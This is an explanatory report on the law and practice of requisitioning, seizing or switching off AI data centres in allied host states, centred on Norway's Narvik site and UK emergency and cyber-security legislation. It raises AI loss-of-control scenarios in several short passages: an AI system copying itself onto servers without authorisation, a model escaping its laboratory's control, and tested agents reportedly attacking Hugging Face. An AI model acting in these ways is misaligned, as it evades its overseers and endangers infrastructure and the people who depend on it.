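# Emergency requisition and seizure of AI computing assets by allied host states

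## What does it mean for a state to requisition an AI data centre?

Requisition is the compulsory taking or use of property by the state for a public need, usually for a limited time and with payment. Governments requisitioned ships, lorries and hotels in past wars, and many still have laws that allow it. An AI data centre is a newer kind of property, made up of one or more large buildings where thousands of specialised chips train and run artificial intelligence models. "Compute" is the industry's term for both the chips, servers and networks and the capacity they supply.

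Much of this compute is outside the country whose companies own or use it. American firms place or rent chips in Norway, Portugal and elsewhere, and some of those machines may hold a model's weights, which are files of numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. In an emergency, a government could badly want to use or switch off machines that are on its own territory but belong to companies from an allied country. The host state is the country where the data centre is located. The home state is the country of the company that owns the hardware or the model, which in most examples is the United States.

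Host governments have begun to think about data centres in terms of security. In *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, a policy chapter on data centres, the Norwegian Government says their ownership and location are both crucial to security interests. It wants the services society most depends on to run from Norway or from allies and partners, and it plans to look into whether the country needs more data centres with Norwegian majority owners. Britain has more data centres than Norway. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) counts over 520, including those not used for AI, with a total capacity of around 2 gigawatts of electrical power, which is expected to exceed 6 gigawatts by 2030.

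### Degrees of control

Requisition is one of several powers a government might use on an AI data centre. The table orders them by how much control of the property they give the state, from least to most.

| Power | What the state does | Who owns the property afterwards | Who runs it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown power | Orders the operator to switch off a data centre or an AI system | The same owner | Nobody, while the order lasts |
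| Direction | Gives the owner or operator a binding order about what to do | The same owner | The operator, on the state's instructions |
| Step-in power | Sends officials to enter and operate a private system themselves | The same owner | State officials |
| Requisition | Takes the property, or the use of it, usually for a time and for payment | Usually the same owner | The state, or a firm it appoints |
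| Expropriation | Takes ownership permanently (nationalisation, when it takes a whole business) | The state | The state, or a firm it appoints |
| Confiscation | Takes the property with no promise of return or payment | The state | The state, or a firm it appoints |

The ranking is based on what the state gains, which can differ considerably from what the owner loses. A shutdown order gives the state no computing capacity but can cost the operator all of the site's revenue. A three-month requisition at a fair rent might hurt the same company less. Expropriation and confiscation give the state much the same control over the machines but differ in what the owner can expect afterwards.

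The borders between these categories are also not sharp. A direction that made an operator give its whole capacity to the defence ministry for a year would closely resemble a requisition, except that the operator would keep possession and its staff would do the work. The label still matters because different laws may govern the two, with different triggers and payment rules.

Norway already has a power of direction specifically for data centres. Section 2-9 of its data-centre regulations, as quoted by the Norwegian Government, allows the national communications authority to oblige operators to run and maintain their services with personnel and technical solutions in Norway during a crisis or emergency. The company keeps its data centre and is responsible for finding the staff.

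### Taking it to use it, taking it to stop it

A government may want to use a data centre or to stop its current use. Norwegian policy shows both motives. The Norwegian Government wants its Total Defence, the country's joint system of military and civilian preparedness, to have data-centre capacity "under national technical and legal control" in peace, crisis and war. It also reports that foreign state actors, posing as legitimate businesses, have rented servers in Norwegian data centres from which they can attack targets in Norway and abroad, and it wants the authorities to be able to stop them.

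It is much easier for a state to stop a data centre than to use one. To use it, the state needs nearly everything to work at once, including power, cooling, chips, network, software, passwords and people who understand the installation. It can stop the data centre by interrupting any one of these, most obviously the electricity. Officials with no knowledge of AI could do this in an afternoon, if they accepted the damage to everybody else's work on the same machines.

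A ministry that wants to use a data centre may need only the chips, on which it could run its own programs or an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files for anyone to run. Or it may want the model kept there by the tenant, the company (such as an AI laboratory) that rents the capacity. Requisitioning the chips is much like requisitioning a ship, but the model is among the tenant's most valuable files, and taking the building does not necessarily deliver it. If the aim is instead to stop a model from running, switching off a site in one country does not stop a copy in another, because a model's weights are files that can be copied.

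### What there is to take, and who has it

One company seldom owns every part of an AI data centre. The site at Narvik, in the far north of Norway, illustrates this, partly because its ownership has changed so fast. Nscale, the British company building it, is a "neocloud". Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) describes neoclouds as firms that fill data centres with chips and lease them to AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

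OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out a plan for Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker to each own half of the site, with OpenAI as an initial customer and 100,000 Nvidia chips in place by the end of 2026. Within nine months, both the ownership and the customer had changed. Aker transferred its half of the venture to Nscale in March 2026 (Aker, 2026) and took a larger stake in Nscale, which Tech.eu puts at around 23 per cent. OpenAI never concluded its agreement for the capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), and Microsoft rented chips there instead, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion at the same site. In ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to get access to compute in Norway.

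Even the Norwegian trade press has struggled to keep track of these changes. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in September, while *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) described the project in November as a collaboration with Microsoft among others. The Bloomberg and ITPro accounts are more reliable because they rest on Nscale's and OpenAI's own statements. An official who listed the parties to serve with an order in the summer of 2025 would have had the wrong owner and the wrong tenant by the following spring.

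**Land and building.** A local property company or specialist data-centre firm often owns the land and building, which are the easiest layer to seize because they cannot be moved. At Narvik, Aker provided the land as part of a $285 million investment in Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Much of the site is still under construction. Fenstad counts three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts (MW), due for completion in 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) lists the Norwegian state's export credit agency among the arrangers of a senior secured loan for the project, which gives lenders a claim on assets of the borrower if it fails to pay. A Norwegian requisition could therefore disrupt financing that a Norwegian public body helped arrange.

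**Power connection.** A grid company normally owns the wires and transformers up to the site. In the Narvik region that company is Nordkraft, which belongs to local municipalities and the Swedish energy firm Jämtkraft, as Nscale (2026) noted when it formed a partnership with Nordkraft in July. Public bodies in the host state therefore already own part of the company that supplies the connection, without using emergency law. A state that requisitions the chips needs this connection to run them, just as a commercial tenant does. Tech.eu reported that Microsoft cancelled a lease at Nscale's planned data centre in Essex, England, after it emerged that the site would probably have no power supply until after 2030.

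**Servers and chips.** These may belong to the company that runs the building, to a cloud company that rents space in it, or to the tenant, and neoclouds often borrow against them. For the Narvik expansion, Nscale is to deliver more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) for Microsoft's use in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Nscale has the chips and Microsoft has a contract to use them, so if Norway requisitioned this layer, it would take hardware from a British company and capacity from an American one, and there would be two home states. Fast network links join the chips into a single large machine, so a state that wanted to use them would do better to leave them in place than to remove them.

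**Management software** starts the servers, divides work among them, monitors them for faults and restricts who can log in. The cloud company generally controls this software, and its administrators may be in another country, so a state that seizes the servers does not automatically gain administrator access. Nscale sells its own cloud platform along with the hardware, and a tenant of Microsoft's size is likely to run its own systems on top.

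The AI developer owns the **model weights**, or holds the rights in them, and often has no direct dealings with the firm that owns the building. If OpenAI does use the Narvik site through Microsoft, any OpenAI weights there would belong to a company whose contract is with Microsoft, which in turn contracts with Nscale. A requisition order addressed to Nscale would not obviously bind OpenAI.

A developer can encrypt its model's weights, so that they are readable only with a key, and keep that key in its home country. This may be the hardest obstacle for a government that wants to obtain the model, but it hardly matters to one that only wants the model switched off.

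Some data-centre staff must be on site to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, while others can work from anywhere. Nscale has set up a local company to manage the Narvik facilities, owned 51 per cent by its Norwegian subsidiary and 49 per cent by Nordkraft, and its vacancies are for facilities, technical and corporate posts in the Narvik area. People in these posts are physically within Norwegian jurisdiction. They know the building and its machinery but not everything that runs on it, and the engineers who know a tenant's model best will probably be in California. Section 2-9 of the Norwegian regulations is meant to close this gap, but it applies to the data-centre operator, which cannot supply expertise that only its tenant has.

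### A hypothetical site

Narvik has a British intermediate owner, which complicates the question of one ally taking another's property. A simpler case is easier to compare across countries' laws. Suppose 20,000 AI chips are in an allied country. A local firm owns the building. A US cloud company owns the servers, and a US laboratory rents them to run its most capable model. The laboratory keeps its encryption keys in the United States. The remaining entries below are assumptions in line with common practice.

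| Layer | Who holds it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Local data-centre firm | Host state |
| Power connection | Regional grid company | Host state |
| Servers and 20,000 chips | US cloud company | Host state |
| Management software | US cloud company | On the servers, with administrators in the United States |
| Model weights | US laboratory | Encrypted copy in the host state, other copies in the United States |
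| Encryption keys | US laboratory | United States |
| Staff | Local firm's technicians; engineers of the two US companies | Technicians on site, most engineers in the United States |

Similar sites exist. In March 2025 the American cloud company CoreWeave announced that it would install a large cluster of Nvidia chips on Bulk Infrastructure's campus at Vennesla, in southern Norway (Bulk Infrastructure, *CoreWeave partners with Bulk*, 2025). The campus covers 300 hectares beside one of Europe's largest transformer stations, and Bulk has secured 400 MW there (Digitalisation World, *CoreWeave partners with Bulk Infrastructure*). The hypothetical adds a single US laboratory as tenant and a firm assumption about its keys.

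The figure of 20,000 chips is also realistic. Nscale (2026) has deployed over 12,600 GPUs for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal, in the first building of another company's campus. The Essex site that Microsoft gave up was to have about 23,000 chips and 50 MW of computing capacity (Dagens PS, *Microsoft drar sig ur efter elproblem*). At the same ratio, 20,000 chips would need some 43 MW, or about 2 per cent of Britain's total data-centre capacity. Requisitioning them would give one ministry a lot of computing power while taking only a small part of any big American company's fleet.

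Three emergencies would give the host state different reasons to act against this site. In a war, it might want the chips for its armed forces and intelligence services immediately and until the fighting ended. In a pandemic, its scientists and health agencies might need computing time for months, when its ally was probably short of it too. The third is an AI emergency, a crisis that an AI system causes or worsens because somebody misuses it or its developers lose control of it. Ministers might then want to shut down the 20,000 chips rather than use them.

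## What property can the UK government take in an emergency?

British ministers who wanted to take the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips quickly would have two main sources of power. The first is the royal prerogative, the powers that the government holds at common law without an Act of Parliament. These powers are old and their limits are uncertain. The second is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary laws called emergency regulations. Part 2 is detailed and gives ministers very broad powers over property, but no government has ever used it.

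### The royal prerogative

At common law the Crown can take or destroy private property to defend the country. Whether it must pay compensation has been harder to settle, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the question twice in the twentieth century.

During the First World War, the War Office took over a London hotel for the Royal Flying Corps, and the owners claimed compensation. The government argued that the prerogative entitled it to the building and that any payment was at its discretion. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the judges rejected this argument because Parliament had already legislated on taking land for defence and provided for compensation. Where a statute covers what the government wants to do, the government must act under that statute and accept its conditions rather than rely on the prerogative.

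The Burmah Oil Company had no such statute to rely on. In 1942 British forces destroyed its installations in Burma to keep the advancing Japanese army from using them. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1965) the judges held that the prerogative made the destruction lawful but that the Crown still owed compensation, except for damage done in battle. Parliament reversed the ruling on compensation with the War Damage Act 1965, which removed the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The Act applied to past losses as well as future ones.

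The 1965 Act covers damage and destruction. If British troops destroyed the 20,000 chips to keep an invader from using them, the US cloud company would have no common-law claim. If the Ministry of Defence kept the chips running for its own work, the Act would not obviously apply, and the company could rely on the reasoning in *Burmah Oil*. But both cases arose from wars, so they give ministers little legal basis for taking property in a pandemic, or in an AI emergency that no enemy caused.

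Even in wartime, *De Keyser* leaves it doubtful whether ministers could take property under the prerogative. The owner's lawyers would argue that Part 2 of the 2004 Act now covers such takings and that ministers have to use it. The government could answer that Part 2 is a power to make law, not a ready-made scheme for taking property, and that its text refers to the prerogative as still existing. Mason (2026), in the University of Exeter paper *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, thinks the prerogative remains available in extreme and urgent circumstances. But he adds that nobody has tested it in that form since the Human Rights Act 1998, and in his plan ministers would turn to it only "when all else fails".

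### What ministers could take in the Second World War

In 1939 the government had a firmer legal basis for taking property. On 24 August, ten days before Britain declared war, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act. The Act let the government make Defence Regulations by Order in Council, a formal decision of the monarch on ministers' advice. These regulations could authorise officials to take possession or control of any property or business. According to Mason, there were 377 Defence Regulations by the end of the war, on subjects from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting.

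The regulations on property let the authorities take possession of land and buildings, requisition goods, and control what firms produced and how. They would have covered most of a data centre. A wartime minister could have taken over the building, requisitioned the servers and instructed the local firm to keep the cooling running.

None of those regulations is available today, and Mason counts the 2004 Act as the only general emergency legislation Britain has left. In 1939 every department also had its part of a "War Book", with checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions for the move to war. The government stopped maintaining one in 2004, but in April 2026 the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, confirmed that it was writing a new one.

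Mason draws a warning from the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who worked on the 1939 version of the book. Its designers wrongly assumed that officials who had never seen it could use it when the time came. Officials taking over an AI data centre would have the same trouble, probably worse, because they would have to deal with several companies in two countries at once.

### The tests before ministers can take anything

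UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) puts the property power in section 22. Three earlier sections determine whether ministers can reach it.

Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or in one of its parts or regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare covers only loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can take place abroad.

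Armed conflict counts as war, so an attack on Norway or Estonia could qualify as an emergency if it threatened serious damage to Britain's security. A severe pandemic would qualify because of the deaths and illness alone.

An AI emergency is less straightforward because the definition doesn't mention AI, so ministers would have to describe the crisis by its effects. An AI system that was disabling the banks' payment systems would be disrupting the supply of money, which is one of the listed kinds of damage. The case would be weaker if the system had copied itself onto servers without authorisation but had done no harm yet, because ministers would have to rely on the part of the definition covering events that "may cause" such damage.

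The list does not include a shortage of compute. The Secretary of State can add the disruption of a further service by order if both Houses of Parliament approve a draft of the order. A government that considered computing capacity essential in itself could therefore add its disruption without a new Act, but it would need to do so before the crisis, or at least before it wanted to take the chips.

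Under section 20, the monarch normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury) can make them instead, so the Defence Secretary could sign alone. The American companies' lawyers would start any challenge with the statement that must be attached to the regulations. In it, whoever makes the regulations must specify the emergency and declare that the measures are appropriate, proportionate to the problem and compatible with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

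Under section 21, ministers can make emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. New rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency, and the need must be urgent. Ministers must also consider existing legislation, but they can make regulations that overlap with it if, for instance, using it would risk serious delay or might not work well enough.

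For the hypothetical site, necessity could be the hardest test to meet. A health department that wanted computing time to design vaccines would have to explain why it could not rent the capacity from this company or another. This would be easier to explain in a war that had cut off other supplies. A flat refusal from the laboratory that rents the chips would help ministers show that they needed compulsion, though months of unhurried negotiation would make it harder to show urgency.

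### What the regulations could do at the site

Ministers who meet those conditions can make any provision that an Act of Parliament or the prerogative could make, if it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. Section 22 lists examples, including "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)".

Part 2 does not define property, and it makes no exception for foreign owners, including companies from allied countries. Land, buildings, servers and chips would all fall within the word's ordinary meaning. It is less certain that model weights would count as property, because they are information as well as files on a disk.

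The other examples on the list would matter nearly as much at a data centre. Regulations can:

- give functions to any named person, so that ministers could appoint a British cloud company to run the servers;
- allow officials to give directions, in writing or by word of mouth, to the local firm and its technicians;
- require people and organisations to perform a function, such as keeping the cooling and the power supply working;
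- set aside other legislation, for example an environmental limit on how long the backup generators may run;
- prohibit specified activities, wording that might also support an order to switch an AI system off;
- provide for the destruction of property, again with or without compensation.

One set of regulations could therefore requisition the servers, give officials step-in powers and direct the local firm. The wording of section 22 covers every degree of control in the table at the start of this report, from shutdown to confiscation. The main obstacle is that the keys and most of the engineers are in the United States. British regulations could make it an offence to withhold help, but that would do little to deter an engineer in California.

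Several limits in section 23 would affect the site. The effect of each measure must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses. Ministers who needed 5,000 chips would struggle to justify taking all 20,000 or, if they needed them for only three months, keeping them permanently. The regulations must also specify which parts or regions of the United Kingdom they apply to. They cannot conscript anyone or ban strikes, so ministers could not use Part 2 to forbid the site's technicians from striking over pay.

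The penalties are light. Regulations can create offences only for disobeying them, disobeying directions under them or obstructing officials, and the maximum penalty is three months in prison or a fine at level 5 of the standard scale. Under the statute, only a magistrates' court, or a sheriff under summary procedure in Scotland, can try these offences. Mason mistakenly writes that a jury must be able to try them. A large cloud company might well accept a fine to protect its customers, so ministers would depend much more on having soldiers or police in the building.

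Emergency regulations also cannot amend the Human Rights Act 1998. Under section 30, courts treat the regulations as secondary legislation and can strike them down, even where they alter an Act of Parliament. Human-rights law restricts taking property without payment, so the phrase "with or without compensation" gives ministers less freedom than it appears to.

### Thirty days at a time

Under sections 26 and 27, emergency regulations last at most 30 days. They lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them.

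| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The regulations take effect and officials enter the site |
| 2 March | The minister lays the regulations before Parliament |
| 8 March | They lapse at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved them |
| 30 March | They lapse at the end of the day in any case, and ministers need new ones to continue |

Each set of regulations needs only one approval from each House, so Mason overstates the requirement by describing it as parliamentary renewal every seven days. The two Houses together can also amend a set or end it early. If either House is away for more than five days, its Speaker has to recall it. Ministers must consult the devolved governments about regulations that affect them, unless the case is urgent. Ministers must also appoint a coordinator for each part or region concerned.

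A ministry would need about seven sets of regulations to keep the chips for six months, and at least thirteen to keep them for a year. Each set would need its own statement that the measures were necessary and proportionate, and two votes in Parliament. This would be tolerable in a pandemic, when Parliament can still meet, but in a long war it would be a considerable nuisance, and ministers would probably ask Parliament for a special Act well before the year was out.

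The lapse of regulations does not undo what officials did under them. If ministers had confiscated the chips outright, the state would presumably still own them on 31 March, whereas if ministers had taken only the use of the chips, they would presumably need new regulations to keep using them. The time limit therefore gives the government a reason to take more than it needs, although the proportionality test discourages this.

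### Why no government has used Part 2

Ministers did not use Part 2 during the Covid-19 pandemic, which looked like the kind of crisis Parliament had written it for. They relied instead on existing public-health law, mainly the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and on the new Coronavirus Act 2020. Mason says people in Whitehall still dispute the reasons.

Ministers may have had a legal reason to pass the Coronavirus Act rather than make emergency regulations. Section 21 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires such regulations to be necessary, which ministers might have struggled to show because they already had public-health powers and had time to pass an Act. The Coronavirus Act was also more practical because it was to last for two years, while emergency regulations would have lasted for 30 days.

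Mason also cites the legal scholar Clive Walker, who thinks politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to face the scrutiny that Part 2 brings. Walker was writing in 2014, so his account cannot show what ministers thought in 2020, though it fits what they did.

This history makes it harder for a data centre's owner to predict how the power would be used. No court has had to decide whether a seizure under Part 2 was necessary or proportionate. The Covid precedent also suggests that ministers who wanted computing capacity in another pandemic would first look for a more specific law, or write one.

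### The gap that the Strategic Defence Review found

The Strategic Defence Review, commissioned by the new Labour government in 2024 and published in June 2025, recommended a Defence Readiness Bill (recommendation 28). The bill would give the government "powers in reserve" in case events escalated towards a war involving Britain or its allies (House of Lords Library, 2026). The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations.

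The reviewers were mainly concerned with timing. They wanted the government to be able to prepare and respond before a crisis became a war, and they found existing legislation too inflexible for this. Ministers can use Part 2, for example, just before an attack, when an emergency is "about to occur" and the need is urgent. It is of little use in a tense year when war is possible but not clearly imminent.

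Officials should prepare to use an AI data centre during that year. They would want to know who owns each layer, who holds the administrator passwords, which other customers use the machines, and how long it would take to load the armed forces' own software. They might also want the operator to keep a handover plan and rehearse it. An emergency regulation requiring all this in peacetime would probably fail the urgency condition, and it would lapse after 30 days anyway.

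The review also called for "ready access to private-sector infrastructure" for military operations. Its suggestions for the Bill included powers to secure enough services for the armed forces, access to critical national infrastructure, and plans to mobilise private and commercial assets. These suggestions could readily extend to data centres, which the government has classed as critical national infrastructure since 2024. The reviewers gave more traditional examples. They thought the Bill could secure commercial facilities if RAF Brize Norton, the air force's largest station, became unavailable, and they mentioned an agreement under which Associated British Ports had given the Ministry of Defence wider access to its ports.

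The ports agreement shows that the government can sometimes get access by asking. The government could sign a similar contract for priority use of computing capacity, at a price fixed in advance. An American cloud company would probably prefer that to requisition, but it might be unable to honour the contract if the US government wanted the same chips or told it not to help.

### A Bill that has not arrived

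The timetable for the Defence Readiness Bill has slipped repeatedly. The day after the review came out, the government told the Lords that it would introduce the Bill around the beginning of 2026. Before the end of that month, defence minister Luke Pollard told a parliamentary committee that it would probably come in a later session. By September 2025 the government had no specific timescale, and in April 2026 Pollard said only that it intended to deliver the legislation within this parliament.

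The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, did not include the Bill. Lord Robertson called the omission a "major failing". In the Commons the Conservatives moved an amendment regretting it, and their spokesman said the Bill was absent because it was not ready, according to Hansard's official record of the debate, *Defence Readiness* (2026). The claim was partisan, but the government's replies did not really contradict it. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told the Lords that the Bill was "being prepared at the moment". On 1 June, when an MP asked for a date, Pollard gave none and answered that ministers were consulting industry and would "get it right", as Hansard's *Defence Readiness Legislation* (2026) records.

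House of Lords Library staff note that John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary on 11 June over the level of defence investment and that Dan Jarvis replaced him. By December, according to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026), Wes Streeting had the job and was promising faster arms buying, more private investment and a new command to coordinate homeland defence. Mason did not expect the Bill before 2027 and thought it could then take years to become law.

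Pollard also told critics that the Armed Forces Bill, which Parliament normally passes every five years to renew its consent to a standing army, already contains readiness measures. The measures that ministers have described concern people and would not give the ministry a right to take a data centre. The Bill would strengthen the strategic reserve and extend the period or circumstances in which the state can recall former regulars, who would keep their right to seek exemption or deferral, as London Business News' *‘Return to service or appeal?’* explains.

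### Does Britain need wider powers?

Mason wants the Defence Readiness Bill to set out in advance how the state would direct companies, universities, banks and infrastructure providers in wartime, and to include mechanisms for nationalisation and industrial planning. He also wants ministers to manage all critical national infrastructure centrally during a war. He argues that a country that waits for the crisis may never get a clear warning, because an adversary would begin with sabotage, cyber-attacks and disinformation while formally at peace.

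Some of Mason's argument does not apply to data centres. He considers Part 2 inadequate for war largely because ministers cannot use it to introduce conscription, ban strikes, create serious offences or change criminal procedure. A government that wanted 20,000 chips would need none of these powers, except possibly the power to ban strikes. In an emergency, section 22 would also let ministers control and prioritise critical infrastructure. Mason writes that Britain has no legal powers to do this, which is roughly accurate as a description of peacetime law.

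Section 22 is the best evidence for the opposite view, that existing powers are enough. It allows "requisition or confiscation" of property, with or without compensation, on the signature of a single Secretary of State, and it is hard to think of a property power that a new Act could add. If Part 2 proved too short-lived, Parliament could pass a special Act within a day, as it did in April 2025 to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces. Part 1 of the 2004 Act also allows some preparation in peacetime. With Parliament's approval, ministers can add organisations to its list of emergency responders, then require them to share information and cooperate with emergency planners. Adding the data-centre firms would give officials some of the knowledge they lack, but no right to take possession of anything.

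Standing powers might also deter investment, a problem that emergency powers largely avoid. If a British statute allowed ministers to commandeer chips in a period of tension, before any emergency existed, American companies would consider it when deciding where to put theirs. Some might choose another country, or keep their most valuable models elsewhere. Part 2 creates a similar risk in theory, but investors are reassured by its strict conditions and the fact that it has never been used.

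On balance, there is a strong case for new legislation on preparation but a weak one for new powers of seizure. A useful Bill could require operators to keep handover plans, let officials inspect sites, and settle in advance how the government would pay for capacity, all without widening the power to take hardware. Mason's own method supports much the same conclusion. He proposes that the government list the powers it would want in war, certify which of them it could already exercise under the 2004 Act, and put as many of the rest as possible in the Defence Readiness Bill. Requisition of a data centre's servers would be among the powers certified under the 2004 Act.

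The defence reviewers were thinking of escalation towards war, and a Bill limited to that would not help a health agency short of computing time. Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, wants a combined national resilience and defence readiness Bill that would also cover pandemics, extreme weather and other civil emergencies. The drafters could extend his version to AI emergencies.

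## Can UK ministers order an AI system or data centre to be switched off?

Ministers who wanted to stop the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips, rather than use them, could try emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act if the crisis was grave enough. Parliament has also been working on a more specific law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill would update the rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres. Part 4 would let ministers give orders to companies on national security grounds.

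Ministers have not proposed a general power to shut down AI, although members of several parties have tried to add one. The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026, when IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as "upcoming", so its wording could still change.

### Directions on national security grounds

Clause 43 is the main power. A minister can give a company a direction after concluding that a security compromise of one of its systems creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The definition of "security compromise" in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) extends beyond hacking to anything that damages a system's availability, functionality or reliability, and anything that makes unauthorised access possible.

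A direction can cover how the company manages the system, measures to protect the essential activity that depends on it, or the appointment of an outside security expert. This scope would easily include an order to disconnect a compromised system or to power it down until engineers had repaired it.

As introduced, clause 43 applied only to companies that the new rules regulate. At the hypothetical site, these would probably include the local firm that operates the building and the US cloud company that owns the servers. It is less clear whether these would include the US laboratory. According to a UK Parliament list of Lords amendments, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the Bill's definitions to find out whether it already covered AI models.

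Government amendments tabled by Baroness Lloyd of Effra would extend clause 43 to any company that ministers name in regulations, if it carries on an activity they consider essential to the economy or to daily life. Ministers could also name a supplier whose goods or services such an activity needs. An AI laboratory whose model ran a bank's fraud checks might well qualify. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations first, but in urgent cases ministers could make them at once and seek approval within 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks. Anything done under the regulations in the meantime would remain valid even if Parliament refused approval.

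A company that disobeys faces a financial penalty. The Secretary of State can have it inspected, notify it of the breach and then issue a "confirmation decision" requiring it to pay. This could be effective against an American cloud company with 20,000 chips in Britain, because it has a lot to lose there. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to let companies appeal to a tribunal on the merits, as the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended. Without that right, a company would have to rely on judicial review, in which the court considers whether the decision was lawful rather than whether it was right.

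It is also unclear how closely Parliament could monitor ministers' directions. In committee, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether a parliamentary mechanism could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted for national security reasons, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer was still following up on that answer two weeks later in a point of order, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

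Clause 43's greatest weakness in an AI emergency is that it concerns threats to the company's own systems. If criminals rented the laboratory's model and used it to attack British hospitals, ministers could direct the hospitals, because the hospitals' systems would be compromised. Ministers would have a much weaker basis for directing the operator of the data centre running the model, because the data centre itself might be working perfectly. The case would be stronger if the model had escaped the laboratory's control and interfered with the servers it was running on.

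### Orders to remove a supplier's product

Baroness Lloyd's amendments would add a separate power to give "vendor-related directions", meant for risks that come from a supplier, such as a foreign company whose equipment might contain a backdoor. The minister would direct the supplier's customer, and could do so only if ministers had named that company in regulations. The customer's use or potential use of the product would have to pose a risk to national security, and the direction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

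The customer could then have to stop using, remove, disable or modify the supplier's goods or services. The supplier could be based anywhere, and the direction could require action outside the United Kingdom. Suppliers from allied countries are not exempt.

At the hypothetical site, ministers could order the US cloud company to disable chips they believed were unsafe. They could not so easily use this power against the model running on those chips, because the laboratory is the cloud company's customer, not its supplier. But the laboratory does supply the banks, hospitals and government contractors that use its model, so ministers could order those customers to stop using it. That would cut the model off from important British users, but it would keep running.

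The procedure suits a planned withdrawal better than an emergency. Ministers would have to consult the customer and the supplier where practicable, allow a reasonable time for compliance and publish a notice. They could skip consultation and limit the notice if national security required it. They could also order the recipient to keep the direction secret, so a British hospital might be unable to tell an American laboratory why it had stopped using the laboratory's model.

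Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring companies to refer planned purchases to them before signing. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, warned that this could force companies to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance. The scheme would at least give a government worried about a future emergency a record of who was buying what.

### New clause 12

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), from a Labour backbencher, is the most detailed British proposal for a shutdown power. It would give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, including the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne and Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake.

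The power depended on an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there was a security or operational compromise of one or more of the systems the Bill protects;
- the use or operation of an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously;
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

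A risk was catastrophic if it was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant loss of defence, national security or intelligence capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This is a high threshold, but it would solve the hospital problem, because ministers could switch off a data centre even if the compromised system was in a hospital 200 miles away.

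Sobel's definition of "used or deployed" is less satisfactory. It covers an AI system only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. It would exclude a model that a laboratory was still testing privately, or one that served only customers abroad. But unreleased models can be dangerous too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Miller recounts in *Cyber security*.

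Most of the clause was about preparing for a shutdown. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring operators of data centres used for AI to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure communication channel for the Secretary of State, and hold regular exercises so that they could receive and carry out an order safely. After a shutdown, an operator could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failure to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence.

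Ministers would have a step-in power if they reasonably believed that an operator was committing such an offence, had committed one or might be about to. They or a person they appointed could then close the premises, turn systems off or do anything else necessary to control the risk.

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would not have to vote on the shutdown, although it must vote on emergency regulations. The clause also set no time limit, so a government could in theory have kept a data centre closed for months without asking Parliament to agree.

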